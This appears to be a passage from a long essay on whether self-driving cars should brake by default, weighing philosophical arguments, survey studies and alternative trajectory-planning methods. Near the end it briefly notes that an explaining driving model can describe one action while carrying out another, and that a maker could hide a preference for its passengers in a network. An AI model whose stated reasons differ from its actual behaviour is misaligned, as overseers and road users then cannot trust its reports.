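They may also count some bad stops as successes. SAE, the engineering society whose definitions most regulators use, commented on the April draft in a paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to report a car that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed one, but not a car that reached the condition in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. It also did not define an unsafe place. If the final text kept that wording, a car that stopped in the middle lane of Wuhan's ring road would have completed its fallback,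 and its maker would not have to report the stop as a failure to reach the condition.

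## Whether braking is a neutral choice

Hölzer notes that Paulo and Kirchmair describe not swerving as a conscious decision to let "fate" take its course, and he suggests that the simplest solution may also be the most prudent. Braking in a crash can still look neutral, as if nobody had made a decision. So can a stop outside a crash, if regulators can count stopping in the middle lane of a ring road as a completed fallback.

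Whether cars should brake by default is a moral question that stopping distances can't settle. A defender of braking could argue that a braking car only allows harm rather than causing it, that it treats everyone alike, that other people can predict what it will do, or that braking is the cautious choice for a designer who is unsure about ethics.

### Doing harm and letting it happen

Many philosophers think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Philippa Foot used this distinction to explain why people judge two cases differently. In one, a judge can prevent a riot that will kill five people only by framing an innocent man, who will die. In the other, a trolley driver can avoid running over five people only by steering onto a track where one person will die. Foot thought the judge must not frame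 the man, because he would be killing one person instead of letting five die. She thought the driver may turn, because he will kill someone either way and may choose the smaller number.

*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) discusses a bystander who can throw a switch to turn the trolley. Like the judge, the bystander would kill one person instead of letting five die, yet most people think turning the trolley is permissible. Foot's explanation therefore seemed incomplete.

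In 2008, Judith Jarvis Thomson changed her mind and decided that the bystander must leave the switch alone. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, sets out her argument, which gives the bystander a third option of turning the trolley onto himself:

1. Morality does not require the bystander to give up his own life.
2. If he is unwilling to pay that price, he can't decently make a stranger pay it. So he must not turn the trolley onto the stranger.
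3. The same is true if he can't sacrifice himself but would have refused to.
4. If he would have been willing, the stranger still hasn't agreed to die, and the bystander may permissibly do nothing.

Shaver objects that the second step shows something about the bystander's character, not about what he may do. Someone who would refuse to blacken his own toenail to save five people should still blacken a stranger's toenail if that would save them. In a related reply, William FitzPatrick argues that morality can't demand that people give up their lives, but the reasons for saving the five remain.

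Hölzer cites Thomson's change of mind in support of braking. Philosophers have never agreed on why redirecting a trolley is permissible, so he suggests they could drop the judgement that it is. In practice, that would mean no longer treating a swerve as an option. But Thomson changed her mind only about bystanders. Shaver reports that she still thought a driver who will kill either one person or five must turn towards the one. Kamm (2024) compares such questions to those of a detective, who wants to know who did it as well as how.

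An automated vehicle is usually much more like the driver. The bystander finds a trolley already rolling, but the car is the danger, and a company put it on the road. Under one rough test, an agent does harm if the harm would not have happened without the agent. Without the car, the pedestrian in front of it would have walked on unhurt. The test has known counterexamples, such as a torturer whose colleague would have taken his place, but no other vehicle would have hit the pedestrian if this one had not. Davnall also points out that the car brakes whether or not it swerves, so neither option is pure inaction. Thomson's later view therefore supports steering towards the smaller number of people, at least where the car can do so without much risk of a skid.

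The comparison with a driver is weaker in Goodall's bridge example, because the bus creates the danger. A car that brakes in its own lane while the bus drives into it causes little of the harm.

Choosing the default in advance makes its designers answerable for the result, but it does not turn every omission into a killing. Critics of the "letting happen" argument often say that nobody can call the default an omission, because a designer chose it months earlier. That doesn't quite follow, because people can deliberately let something happen. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone lets a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune. That person planned the death but allowed it rather than caused it. The stronger objection to the "letting happen" argument is that the car itself runs into somebody.

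A better defence of braking doesn't depend on calling it an omission. In *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations*, the criminal lawyer Coca-Vila (2017) imagines a car whose brakes suddenly fail and which can save its only occupant by mounting the pavement and killing a pedestrian. He argues that the occupant's wish to survive does not make this killing lawful. He also rejects minimising total harm, because it adds up gains and losses as if everyone involved were a single person. Like Hölzer's fairness argument, his argument counts against swerving into a bystander but not against swerving into an empty lane.

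A car that stops in ordinary traffic can also do harm by standing still. Foot gives the example of an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up. Similarly, a car that has stopped in front of a fire engine holds up the crew by not moving.

### The same rule for everyone

A car that always brakes in its lane does not need to know anyone's age, gender or status. Paulo and colleagues call this impartiality, using the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition. A choice is impartial in this sense if certain considerations, here the possible victims' personal characteristics, do not influence it.

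They distinguish impartiality from equal treatment. Suppose staying on course would kill a woman and swerving would kill a man. A car that always stays on course is impartial, but the woman dies because she happened to be in its way. A random choice would have given her and the man an equal chance of surviving.

A defender of braking can reply that a random choice would endanger a man who was previously safe, and that the chances even out over time because the same people are sometimes in front of a car and sometimes beside it. But some people are in the more dangerous place much more often than others.

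Coca-Vila describes a car that has to choose between a careless pedestrian in front and a motorcyclist who is following too closely. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist hits the rear window and dies; otherwise, the car kills the pedestrian. Suppose, with invented figures, that always braking leads to 10 deaths a year in a city of a million people, and that eight of the dead are among the 100,000 residents who ride motorcycles. A rider's risk is then 8 in 100,000 a year, 36 times everyone else's, even though the software applies the same rule to everybody.

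That may still be fair, because riders can leave more room in front of them. This argument is harder to make for a frail man who crosses the road slowly and so spends more time in front of cars. Hölzer raises the broader worry that a system could reduce total crashes while shifting risk from people in cars to people outside them.

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) agree with Goodall that everyday driving constantly shifts risk between people, and argue that "hitting the brakes" can't avoid the questions this raises. They showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of traffic situations and recorded which manoeuvres the participants preferred. Their preferences differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions, and they were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. The survey did not concern emergencies, but it suggests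 that people care about who bears a risk as well as how large it is.

Braking has the merit of being impartial. But Paulo and colleagues point out that always swerving right would be impartial too, so impartiality can't be the reason to choose braking in particular.

### A car that others can predict

Davnall reports an argument about railways that Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids took from the philosopher Allen Wood. Even a well-meaning person who climbs a trackside fence to move the equipment may interfere with safety systems they know nothing about. A signal operator should follow the company's safety policy, because it may depend on everyone doing their part. A car on a public road is in much the same position as the operator, because other people plan around what they expect it to do. Most drivers already expect a car to brake for an obstacle.

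Predictable braking helps the driver behind most, since he can leave a bigger gap if he knows that the car in front may stop suddenly. It does much less for the person about to be hit. A pedestrian 10 metres in front of a car doing 50 km/h has about 0.7 seconds, which is hardly enough time to react. People who know that a car will always brake may also step out or cut in more readily, which could remove some of the safety benefit.

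In ordinary traffic, braking by default can make a car harder to predict. A driver following a robotaxi can see a child run into the road, but he can't see that the software is unsure about a sign or that a remote assistant hasn't answered, so a stop for either reason surprises him. Slowing gradually with the hazard lights on would help, although he still wouldn't know whether to wait or go round. The argument that braking is predictable is therefore strongest when everyone can see why the car is braking.

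### When the designer is unsure about ethics

A designer may know all the facts about a situation and still not know which moral view is correct, a problem philosophers call moral uncertainty. A cautious designer might choose the option that does the least harm according to most of the views she takes seriously, and prefer one that the car can undo if she turns out to be wrong. Braking meets this description only in some situations.

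| Situation | Does braking do least harm on most views? | Can the car undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian 10 metres ahead at 50 km/h, with nobody close behind | Yes, because it slows the impact and endangers nobody else | No, but a swerve would not have missed her |
| An obstacle 50 metres ahead at 108 km/h, with an empty lane beside the car | No, because a swerve would probably hurt nobody | No |
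| A confusing sign on a quiet side street | Yes, because the stop is only a small nuisance | Yes, by driving on |
| A confusing sign in the middle lane of a ring road | Often not, because the stop itself is dangerous | Only if nobody has hit the car first |
| A doubt about how to get past an approaching fire engine | No, if stopping blocks it | The car can move, but the crew can't get the lost minutes back |

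The default is easiest to defend for the stop on the side street. The car can wait, ask for help and drive on, so a mistake does little harm on any plausible view. In a crash, braking doesn't keep the other options open. A car travelling at 108 km/h needs about 47 metres to steer round an obstacle. If the obstacle is 50 metres ahead and the car brakes first, in less than a fifth of a second it will be too close to steer round it.

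Counting how many views favour an option also ignores how strongly each view objects to the alternatives. The following example uses invented figures to take this into account. A designer thinks there is a 60% chance that a car should simply minimise deaths, and a 40% chance that it must not steer into anyone who wasn't already in danger. She judges that if the second view is correct, such a swerve is as bad as ten extra deaths. In her scenario, braking will kill two people and swerving will kill one bystander.

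If the first view is correct, braking is worse by one death. Multiplied by the view's 60% probability, this counts as 0.6 against braking. If the second view is correct, swerving is worse by ten, which at 40% probability counts as 4 against swerving. The designer should therefore program the car to brake, even though she thinks it is probably the wrong choice. But if braking would kill ten people instead of two, it is worse by nine deaths on the first view, which counts as 5.4, and the car should swerve. Swerving becomes the better choice when braking would cause about seven extra deaths.

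Moral uncertainty can therefore justify braking when the options are fairly close, but not regardless of the harm. The result also depends on the figure of ten. Someone who sees a swerve into a bystander as equal to a hundred deaths would brake in both cases, and philosophers don't agree on how to compare a wrong under one theory with a wrong under another.

### What people say they want

People seem to find braking in the lane acceptable even when another option carries a lower risk. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 participants in total. In the first, an automated vehicle had to stay in its lane or swerve, and either choice could lead to a collision with another road user. Participants knew how likely each collision was in some cases, which the researchers call risk, but not in others, which they call uncertainty.

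People's choices and moral judgements varied considerably with the probabilities under risk, but less under uncertainty. Meder and colleagues conclude that people consider staying in the lane and making an emergency stop a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise expected loss. For example, if a car had a 50% chance of hitting someone in its lane and a 40% chance of hitting someone equally vulnerable by swerving, swerving would minimise expected loss, but a person with this preference might still want the car to stay in its lane and brake.

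In the second experiment, participants judged a car that had already hit someone. People often judge a decision more harshly once they know it ended badly, and they tend to think in hindsight that the outcome was easier to foresee. Both effects were weaker when the car had stayed in its lane than when it had swerved.

The preference isn't absolute, since it changed with the probabilities. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a later review of the debate, adds that more participants favoured swerving when the probabilities were unknown than when they were known. This counts against braking as the default, because real cars rarely know the exact probabilities. But the share who favour swerving when the probabilities are known depends on which probabilities the researchers choose, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

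Later and related studies used different designs and had mixed results. Paulo and colleagues found that 76% of answers favoured an impartial rule when the rule was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random, and 61% when it was to alternate between victims. But the brakes in their scenarios had failed, so participants were judging a car that stays on course without braking.

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* found a much smaller effect. Participants chose between the lives of one pedestrian and one passenger. In the first study, the pedestrian would die if the car stayed on course. In the second, which had 848 participants, the car had to steer into the pedestrian to kill him. About a quarter of participants sacrificed the pedestrian in each study. The largest change in any group was a fall in that share from 38.1% to 29.1%, which suggests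 a slight preference for leaving the car on its path. Participants' choices depended more on who would die than on whether the car had to turn.

Injury risks also affect what people want a self-driving car to do. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants decided whether a car should protect its driver or five pedestrians. They required a higher risk to the pedestrians before they would endanger the driver more, but they were willing to protect the pedestrians even when the driver's risk was somewhat higher. Their choices were closer to weighing risks than to following a fixed default.

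These findings can help a regulator judge whether the public will accept a braking rule. They also suggest that public judgements of the rule will stay fairly steady after a bad crash, which is valuable to a carmaker. But a manoeuvre that attracts less blame does not necessarily injure fewer people. Because Meder and colleagues asked about imminent collisions, their results also can't show that people want a car to stop in traffic whenever it meets unfamiliar roadworks.

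### Who answers for a default

Coca-Vila argues that programmers can't excuse a car's response as instinct, as a human driver could, because they set it in advance. He leaves open whether the manufacturer, the programmer or the user is legally responsible for the damage.

Programming in advance can also make a harmful rule easier to justify. Coca-Vila contrasts the programmer with a shipwrecked sailor in an ancient puzzle, who kills his companion on a plank to save himself. Unlike the sailor, the programmer doesn't know who the victim will be or whether the situation will ever happen, so nobody can accuse her of singling anyone out.

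A default makes it harder to tell what anyone decided. Suppose two companies' cars brake in the same unusual situation and injure the same number of people. The first company had studied the situation, compared braking with steering and recorded why it chose to brake. The second had never considered the situation, so its cars braked by default. Only the first company can explain why braking was better than the alternatives.

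The second company can say in its defence that nobody can give a reasoned answer to a case nobody foresaw. The car needs some instruction for such cases, and a company that admits its ignorance and picks a cautious one has arguably behaved well. A critic can answer that the company still chose braking over other defaults and decided how much doubt should trigger it. The company can owe injured people an explanation and compensation even if its choice was reasonable. Whether it also deserves blame depends largely on whether it should have foreseen the situation.

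The public may not blame the people who made these choices. A study publicised by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development (2019) found that people blame drivers more than their automated cars when both make mistakes. Iyad Rahwan, one of the study's researchers, warned that the public might react too weakly to such crashes, and that regulators might then have to step in. The finding applies to cars that share control with a person, such as those with lane-keeping systems, and not to robotaxis, which have no driver to blame. When control is shared, people could blame the driver even if the car's braking default contributed to the crash.

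A company can also excuse itself only once for not foreseeing a situation. After the first crash or blocked road, it knows that its rules don't cover that situation. If it keeps braking as the default, it has chosen braking for that situation and needs a reason that applies to it.

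## Other ways to fill the gaps

Once a company knows that its rules miss a situation, it can add a rule, keep its cars away from places where the situation might arise, or have remote assistants handle it. But if a car first encounters the situation a second before a crash, its own software has to decide what to do. The software could compare the expected harm of each option, follow the duty of care that drivers already owe each other, weigh the reasons of everyone affected, or apply what it has learned from human judgements.

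### The helmet problem

Goodall's severity formula could replace a default, because a car using it always takes the trajectory with the lowest expected harm. Rules can't conflict under this approach, because the formula combines everything they protect into a single number.

Goodall didn't want a car to use this formula alone. Suppose the car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, and a crash kills a rider with a helmet 30% of the time and a rider without one 50% of the time (invented figures). A car using the formula would always hit the rider with the helmet. For the same reason, it would hit the vehicle with the better safety rating. If its designers measured damage in dollars, it would hit the cheaper vehicle. Goodall thought many people would find it unfair to target those who had paid for protection.

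Such a car might also discourage riders from wearing helmets, but this effect should be tiny because so few riders will ever be one of two possible targets. The unfairness is the stronger objection, but a car that avoided it by ignoring helmets and picking a rider at random would kill 40% of the time instead of 30%, which means one more death in every ten such crashes.

### A planner that shares out risk

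In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) kept the calculation but tried to make it fairer. Their planner estimates the risk that each possible trajectory poses to each road user, including the car's occupants. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by a harm score between 0 and 1, which they based on American crash data about serious injuries. The score depends on the vehicles' masses and speeds, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person has a vehicle body around them.

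The planner doesn't use helmets, age or gender as inputs, so it can't target a rider for wearing a helmet. Goodall's worry about safer vehicles is harder to remove. The model calculates how much a crash changes each vehicle's speed, and the lighter vehicle's speed always changes more. If a 1,500 kg automated vehicle hits a 1,000 kg car head-on at a closing speed of 60 km/h, the car's speed changes by 36 km/h and the automated vehicle's by 24 km/h. If the car weighs 2,500 kg, its speed changes by 22.5 km/h and the automated vehicle's by 37.5 km/h. If the two weigh the same, each changes speed by 30 km/h.

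The two changes in speed always add up to 60. Except in very violent crashes, the harm score rises more and more steeply with the change in speed, so an even split does the least total harm. Other things being equal, the planner would therefore hit the vehicle closest in weight to its own car. Goodall had rejected much the same idea in 2014, when he considered cars that aim at whichever vehicle is most compatible with them in a crash.

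The fairness comes from the way the planner combines the risks:

J(risk) = w₁ · J(average) + w₂ · J(gap) + w₃ · J(worst) − w₁ · J(responsibility)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts:

- **Average** is the mean risk over all road users.
- **Gap** is the average difference in risk between any two of them.
- **Worst** is the greatest harm that any possible collision could do, however unlikely, raised to a power γ.
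- **Responsibility** is a discount on the risk to people who helped to create the danger.

In this invented example, a car passes a cyclist on a road with a crash barrier on the other side. Risks are shown as chances in a million, and the last column weights the average and the gap equally.

| Path | Risk to occupants | Risk to cyclist | Average | Gap | Average plus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
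| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Move towards the barrier | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Move even closer to the barrier | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If only the average counted, the car would pass close to the cyclist. The gap term rightly prevents this, but the car then takes the third path, which is worse for its occupants than the second and no better for the cyclist. This illustrates what philosophers call the levelling-down objection, that a measure of equality can improve just because somebody becomes worse off. Giving the gap any weight between about 0.07 and 0.5 would make the car take the second path.

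The power γ matters just as much. A possible crash with a harm score of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the cost if γ is 1, which far outweighs a risk of one in a thousand. If γ is 10, it adds only about 0.001. Geisslinger and colleagues leave γ and the weights for society to agree on, and suggest that countries or even individual users might choose different values.

The responsibility term needs a correction before anyone uses it. The average divides each person's risk by the number of road users, but the printed formula doesn't divide the discount in the same way. With ten people on the road, a discount of more than a tenth would outweigh a person's share of the average, so the car could lower its cost function by endangering that person. This is probably a mistake, since Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to rule out rewarding the car for putting someone at risk.

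The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed it, the car stays behind them. If no trajectory meets the planner's requirements, the planner ignores comfort and progress and takes the trajectory with the lowest risk cost. It therefore always selects a trajectory when principles conflict, and it brakes only if braking scores best.

### What the simulations found

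Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner with equal weights through 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The car's occupants were about as safe with the equal-weight planner as with the selfish one, and other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less risk.

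In the simulated crashes, the fair and selfish planners did similar harm to road users outside the car, taken as one group. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of crashes and unavoidable errors in the risk model. They also left the responsibility term out of the tests because the simulated road users never reacted to the car.

Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo, who proposed the human-rights tie-breaker, replied in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises the debate, including the objections that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that its principles can directly conflict. In the cyclist example, a low average conflicts with a small gap, and the weights determine the result without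 justifying it.

Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner assesses every risk from the car's own point of view. This criticism is only partly fair, because the planner does calculate a separate harm for each party. But it doesn't account for how well other people can predict what the car will do. For example, a car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may calculate that it has enough room, even though the other driver hasn't seen it approaching.

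Their own planner estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do. In one merging scenario, it takes a narrow gap if the other drivers can predict the car's behaviour well, and otherwise slows down and waits for a larger one. They simulated 683 scenarios with planners that minimised the car's own risk, other people's risk, or both. Minimising both, rather than only the car's own risk, cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. Minimising only other people's risk led to the highest total risk, because it put the car in so much danger.

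These results show that a small sacrifice by the car can considerably reduce the risk to others, at least as the planner measures it. They are weaker evidence about crashes, because Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand and those drivers never reacted to the car. Whether a car must make such a sacrifice is also a legal question, which Goodall discussed in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (2014) for cases where a car could accept a small risk to protect others from an equal or greater one.

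### The duty of care

Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford University, rejects calculations about who is likely to be hurt. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he argues that traffic law, court decisions and jury instructions already contain a social contract between drivers. The contract centres on a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. He developed the approach with engineers at Ford and published it with D'Amato, Dancel and others in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022).

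The software needs to know the traffic rules, who has broken them, and which space around the car is clear. It then works like this:

1. The car obeys traffic law unless it has to break it to avoid a collision.
2. If somebody else breaks their duty to the car, it still does everything physically possible to avoid hitting them.
3. It never does so by violating its duty to a third person.

Gerdes applies this to a cyclist who suddenly enters the car's lane. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the double yellow line to miss the cyclist. If another car is coming, it stays out of that lane and brakes as hard as it can, even if a computer predicts that hitting the other car would hurt people less. Gerdes doubts that any computer could predict this reliably. He also sees no reason why a driver who has obeyed the law should suffer for the cyclist's mistake.

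Goodall's "brake and evade" doesn't specify where the car should go, whereas this rule lets it evade only into space where it endangers nobody else. This rule also requires more than Davnall's straight-line stop, because a car that can safely steer around the cyclist must do so.

The approach ignores how much harm each option does. For example, a car might have to scrape an empty parked car to avoid hitting the cyclist. The duty of care normally covers other people's property, so step 3 seems to forbid the scrape, though hardly anyone would want the car to hit the cyclist instead. The approach needs at least Goodall's rule that property damage is preferable to injury.

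Gerdes expects the remaining collisions to result from somebody else's breach, a mechanical failure, a fallen tree or a sinkhole. In the last three cases nobody may be at fault, and he doesn't say what the car should do. If a tree falls in front of the car and traffic fills the next lane, the ban on harming third parties still applies, so the car brakes and hits the tree. But suppose a tyre bursts and the car slides towards one pedestrian on the left and another on the right. It owes both of them the same duty and will break it either way. The car also can't settle the conflict with whoever created it, because the danger comes from the car itself and its passengers have done nothing wrong.

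Fault can also be unclear when someone has broken a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues borrow the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's distinction between a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly and one who is running for his life. Gerdes's method handles this better than giving less weight to the pedestrian's risk would, because the car has to do everything it safely can for either pedestrian.

### Reasons for passing a cyclist

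Gerdes thinks an automated vehicle should break traffic law only to avoid a collision. A car that followed this rule would wait behind the parked van until the van moved, even if the next lane was empty. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts like this in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*.

One proposal is based on meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about automated weapons. Among other conditions, it requires that a machine's behaviour respond to the reasons of the people it affects. To find out what those reasons are, researchers interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 categories, including safety, legality, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local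 customs.

They then showed the experts a video in which an automated vehicle, taking a passenger to an important meeting, catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A double yellow line forbids overtaking, but the oncoming lane is empty.

Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly mentioned the law and safety. Only one, a specialist in the legal side of automated driving, said it should stay behind. Several thought it should overtake, because a slow car holds up traffic, frustrates its passengers and can make the cyclist nervous. Some experts thought overtaking was risky, while others saw a risk in disrupting traffic by staying behind.

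Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the interviews:

- Safety always comes first.
- If strict obedience to the law would defeat legitimate aims such as comfort or efficiency, the car should do the practical thing, provided that it fully maintains safety.
- Obeying the law remains the default, and the car may depart from it only within careful limits.

Under these guidelines, the car crosses the line to pass the parked van, at least if the road is clear. But overtaking a cyclist always carries some risk, so a literal reader could say that it never fully maintains safety. One of the experts similarly said that a car aiming for zero risk might not move at all. An engineer would have to add a threshold, as with a strict ranking of rules.

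The interviews are a good source of reasons but weak evidence of what experts want. The interviewers asked what would happen next in the video, so only people who volunteered an opinion said what the car should do. Several who predicted that the car would overtake also assumed a human driver would take over, which is impossible in an empty robotaxi.

Some of the same researchers turned reasons into numbers. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, scored four ways of dealing with a cyclist who is riding at 5 km/h. They represented three people: a policymaker who wants the car in its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants space and dislikes having a car close behind. Each gives a trajectory a score between 0 and 1 at every moment. The method averages these over the manoeuvre and combines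 them:

S = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

Each F is one person's average score, and each w is that person's weight. B, a penalty for unequal weights, multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number, so it can't change which trajectory is chosen.

With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, which is worrying for a method meant to respect the cyclist's reasons. The scoring functions help explain this result. Assuming they use metres and seconds, each metre closer than a set distance cuts the cyclist's score for that moment by about 18%, and so does each second of following beyond a set time. A close pass is also brief, so averaging the score over time reduces its effect.

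Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that different weights changed which option won. This weakness has more to do with trading reasons against each other than with a poor choice of weights. A rulebook that ranked clearance first would reject the close pass, however long the driver had waited.

Their system looks for other trajectories only when the current one's score falls below 0.7, which is a useful trigger. If a car were stuck behind a cyclist, the score for obeying the line would eventually fall low enough to start that search, even though no sensor had failed and the rules still covered the situation.

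### Learned judgement inside the rules

In Phase 2 of Goodall's proposal, a neural network learns human judgement from people's scores, so nobody has to state their reasons. The car would take the action with the highest predicted score among those the Phase 1 rules allow. Goodall thought this might work because ALVINN, an early automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University, had learned to steer from two minutes of human driving.

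This approach suits situations that the rules don't cover. If a fallen tree leaves room for one car at a time, the rules allow the car to go or to wait, and the network can choose. The approach works less well when two rules conflict. Goodall wanted the rules to act as boundaries, but in a conflict every option may break one of them, which leaves the network with no permitted option.

A priority order would solve part of this. The software could first discard every trajectory that another one beats under the ranked rules, then let the network choose among the rest. In the parked van example, if clearance ranked first and the other two rules were left unranked, the car would never squeeze past. The network would choose only between crossing the line and stopping, and people's scores could reflect how long the car had waited and whether anyone was coming.

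The raters would bring their own biases. Meder and colleagues found that people judge a swerve more harshly once they know it ended badly, so raters should score an action before they see the result. Goodall warned that a network trained on too narrow a set of examples can learn a morality nobody intended, "similar to an extremist". A manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers in the network, and outsiders might discover it only from years of crash statistics.

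Developers have built parts of this system. In 2025, Waymo released WOD-E2E, a dataset of 4,021 recordings of rare driving situations. Human raters scored possible paths at critical moments, and a model scores well if its path is close to one they rated highly. This is close to what Goodall described, but the score mixes several abilities, so a model can do badly because it predicts poorly what people value or because it fails to detect a cone. To test how a model handles conflicting rules, researchers would need to keep the scene the same and change one consideration at a time, such as the length of the wait behind the van.

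Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1*, also from 2025, produces a short explanation in words along with its planned path, which is what Goodall wanted in Phase 3. Such a model can describe one action and carry out another, so its developers trained it to make the explanation and the path agree. Their agreement still doesn't prove that the explanation caused the choice.

In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (2021), De Freitas and colleagues point out that people presume a human who passes a driving test has enough common sense for new situations, but think automated vehicles probably shouldn't get the same benefit of the doubt. This applies especially to a learned model, since a sensible explanation in one scene is little guarantee that the model will behave sensibly in the next.

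### Where a default is still necessary

The four methods would probably handle these situations as follows.

| Situation | Comparing harm, with fairness terms | Duty of care | Weighing reasons | Learning within rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyclist swerves in and the oncoming lane is empty | Steers round if that lowers the risk cost | Steers round | Steers round, because safety comes first | Steers round if raters preferred it |
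| A parked van blocks the lane beside a solid line, with nobody coming | Crosses if the time saved outweighs the added risk | Waits | Crosses | Depends on the raters |
| A tyre bursts and the car slides towards one of two pedestrians | Takes the path with the lowest risk cost | No answer | No answer, because safety counts on both sides | Follows the most similar examples |
| The car can't identify an object ahead | Relies on a guess about what the object is | Can't tell whether it owes the object a duty | Can't tell whose reasons count | May be confidently wrong |

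Comparing harm comes closest to removing the default, because it can rank any two trajectories and account for uncertainty. If an object on the road is probably a tarpaulin but has a 1% chance of being a person, the planner can include that 1% in its calculation. But in an unfamiliar scene, the perception software may have no good basis for estimating that probability.

Cars that follow a duty of care or weigh reasons need a default less often, but they still need one, and both approaches also use obeying traffic law as a default. Learned judgement always produces a score, so a car that relies on it may never detect when a default is needed. The car then needs a separate check for unfamiliar scenes and an action to take when the check detects one.

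Every method also needs time to compute. A planner like the one Veer and colleagues built takes about a tenth of a second per round of planning, and a car at 108 km/h travels three metres in that time. If the calculation fails or finishes late, the car has to follow an instruction that engineers stored beforehand.
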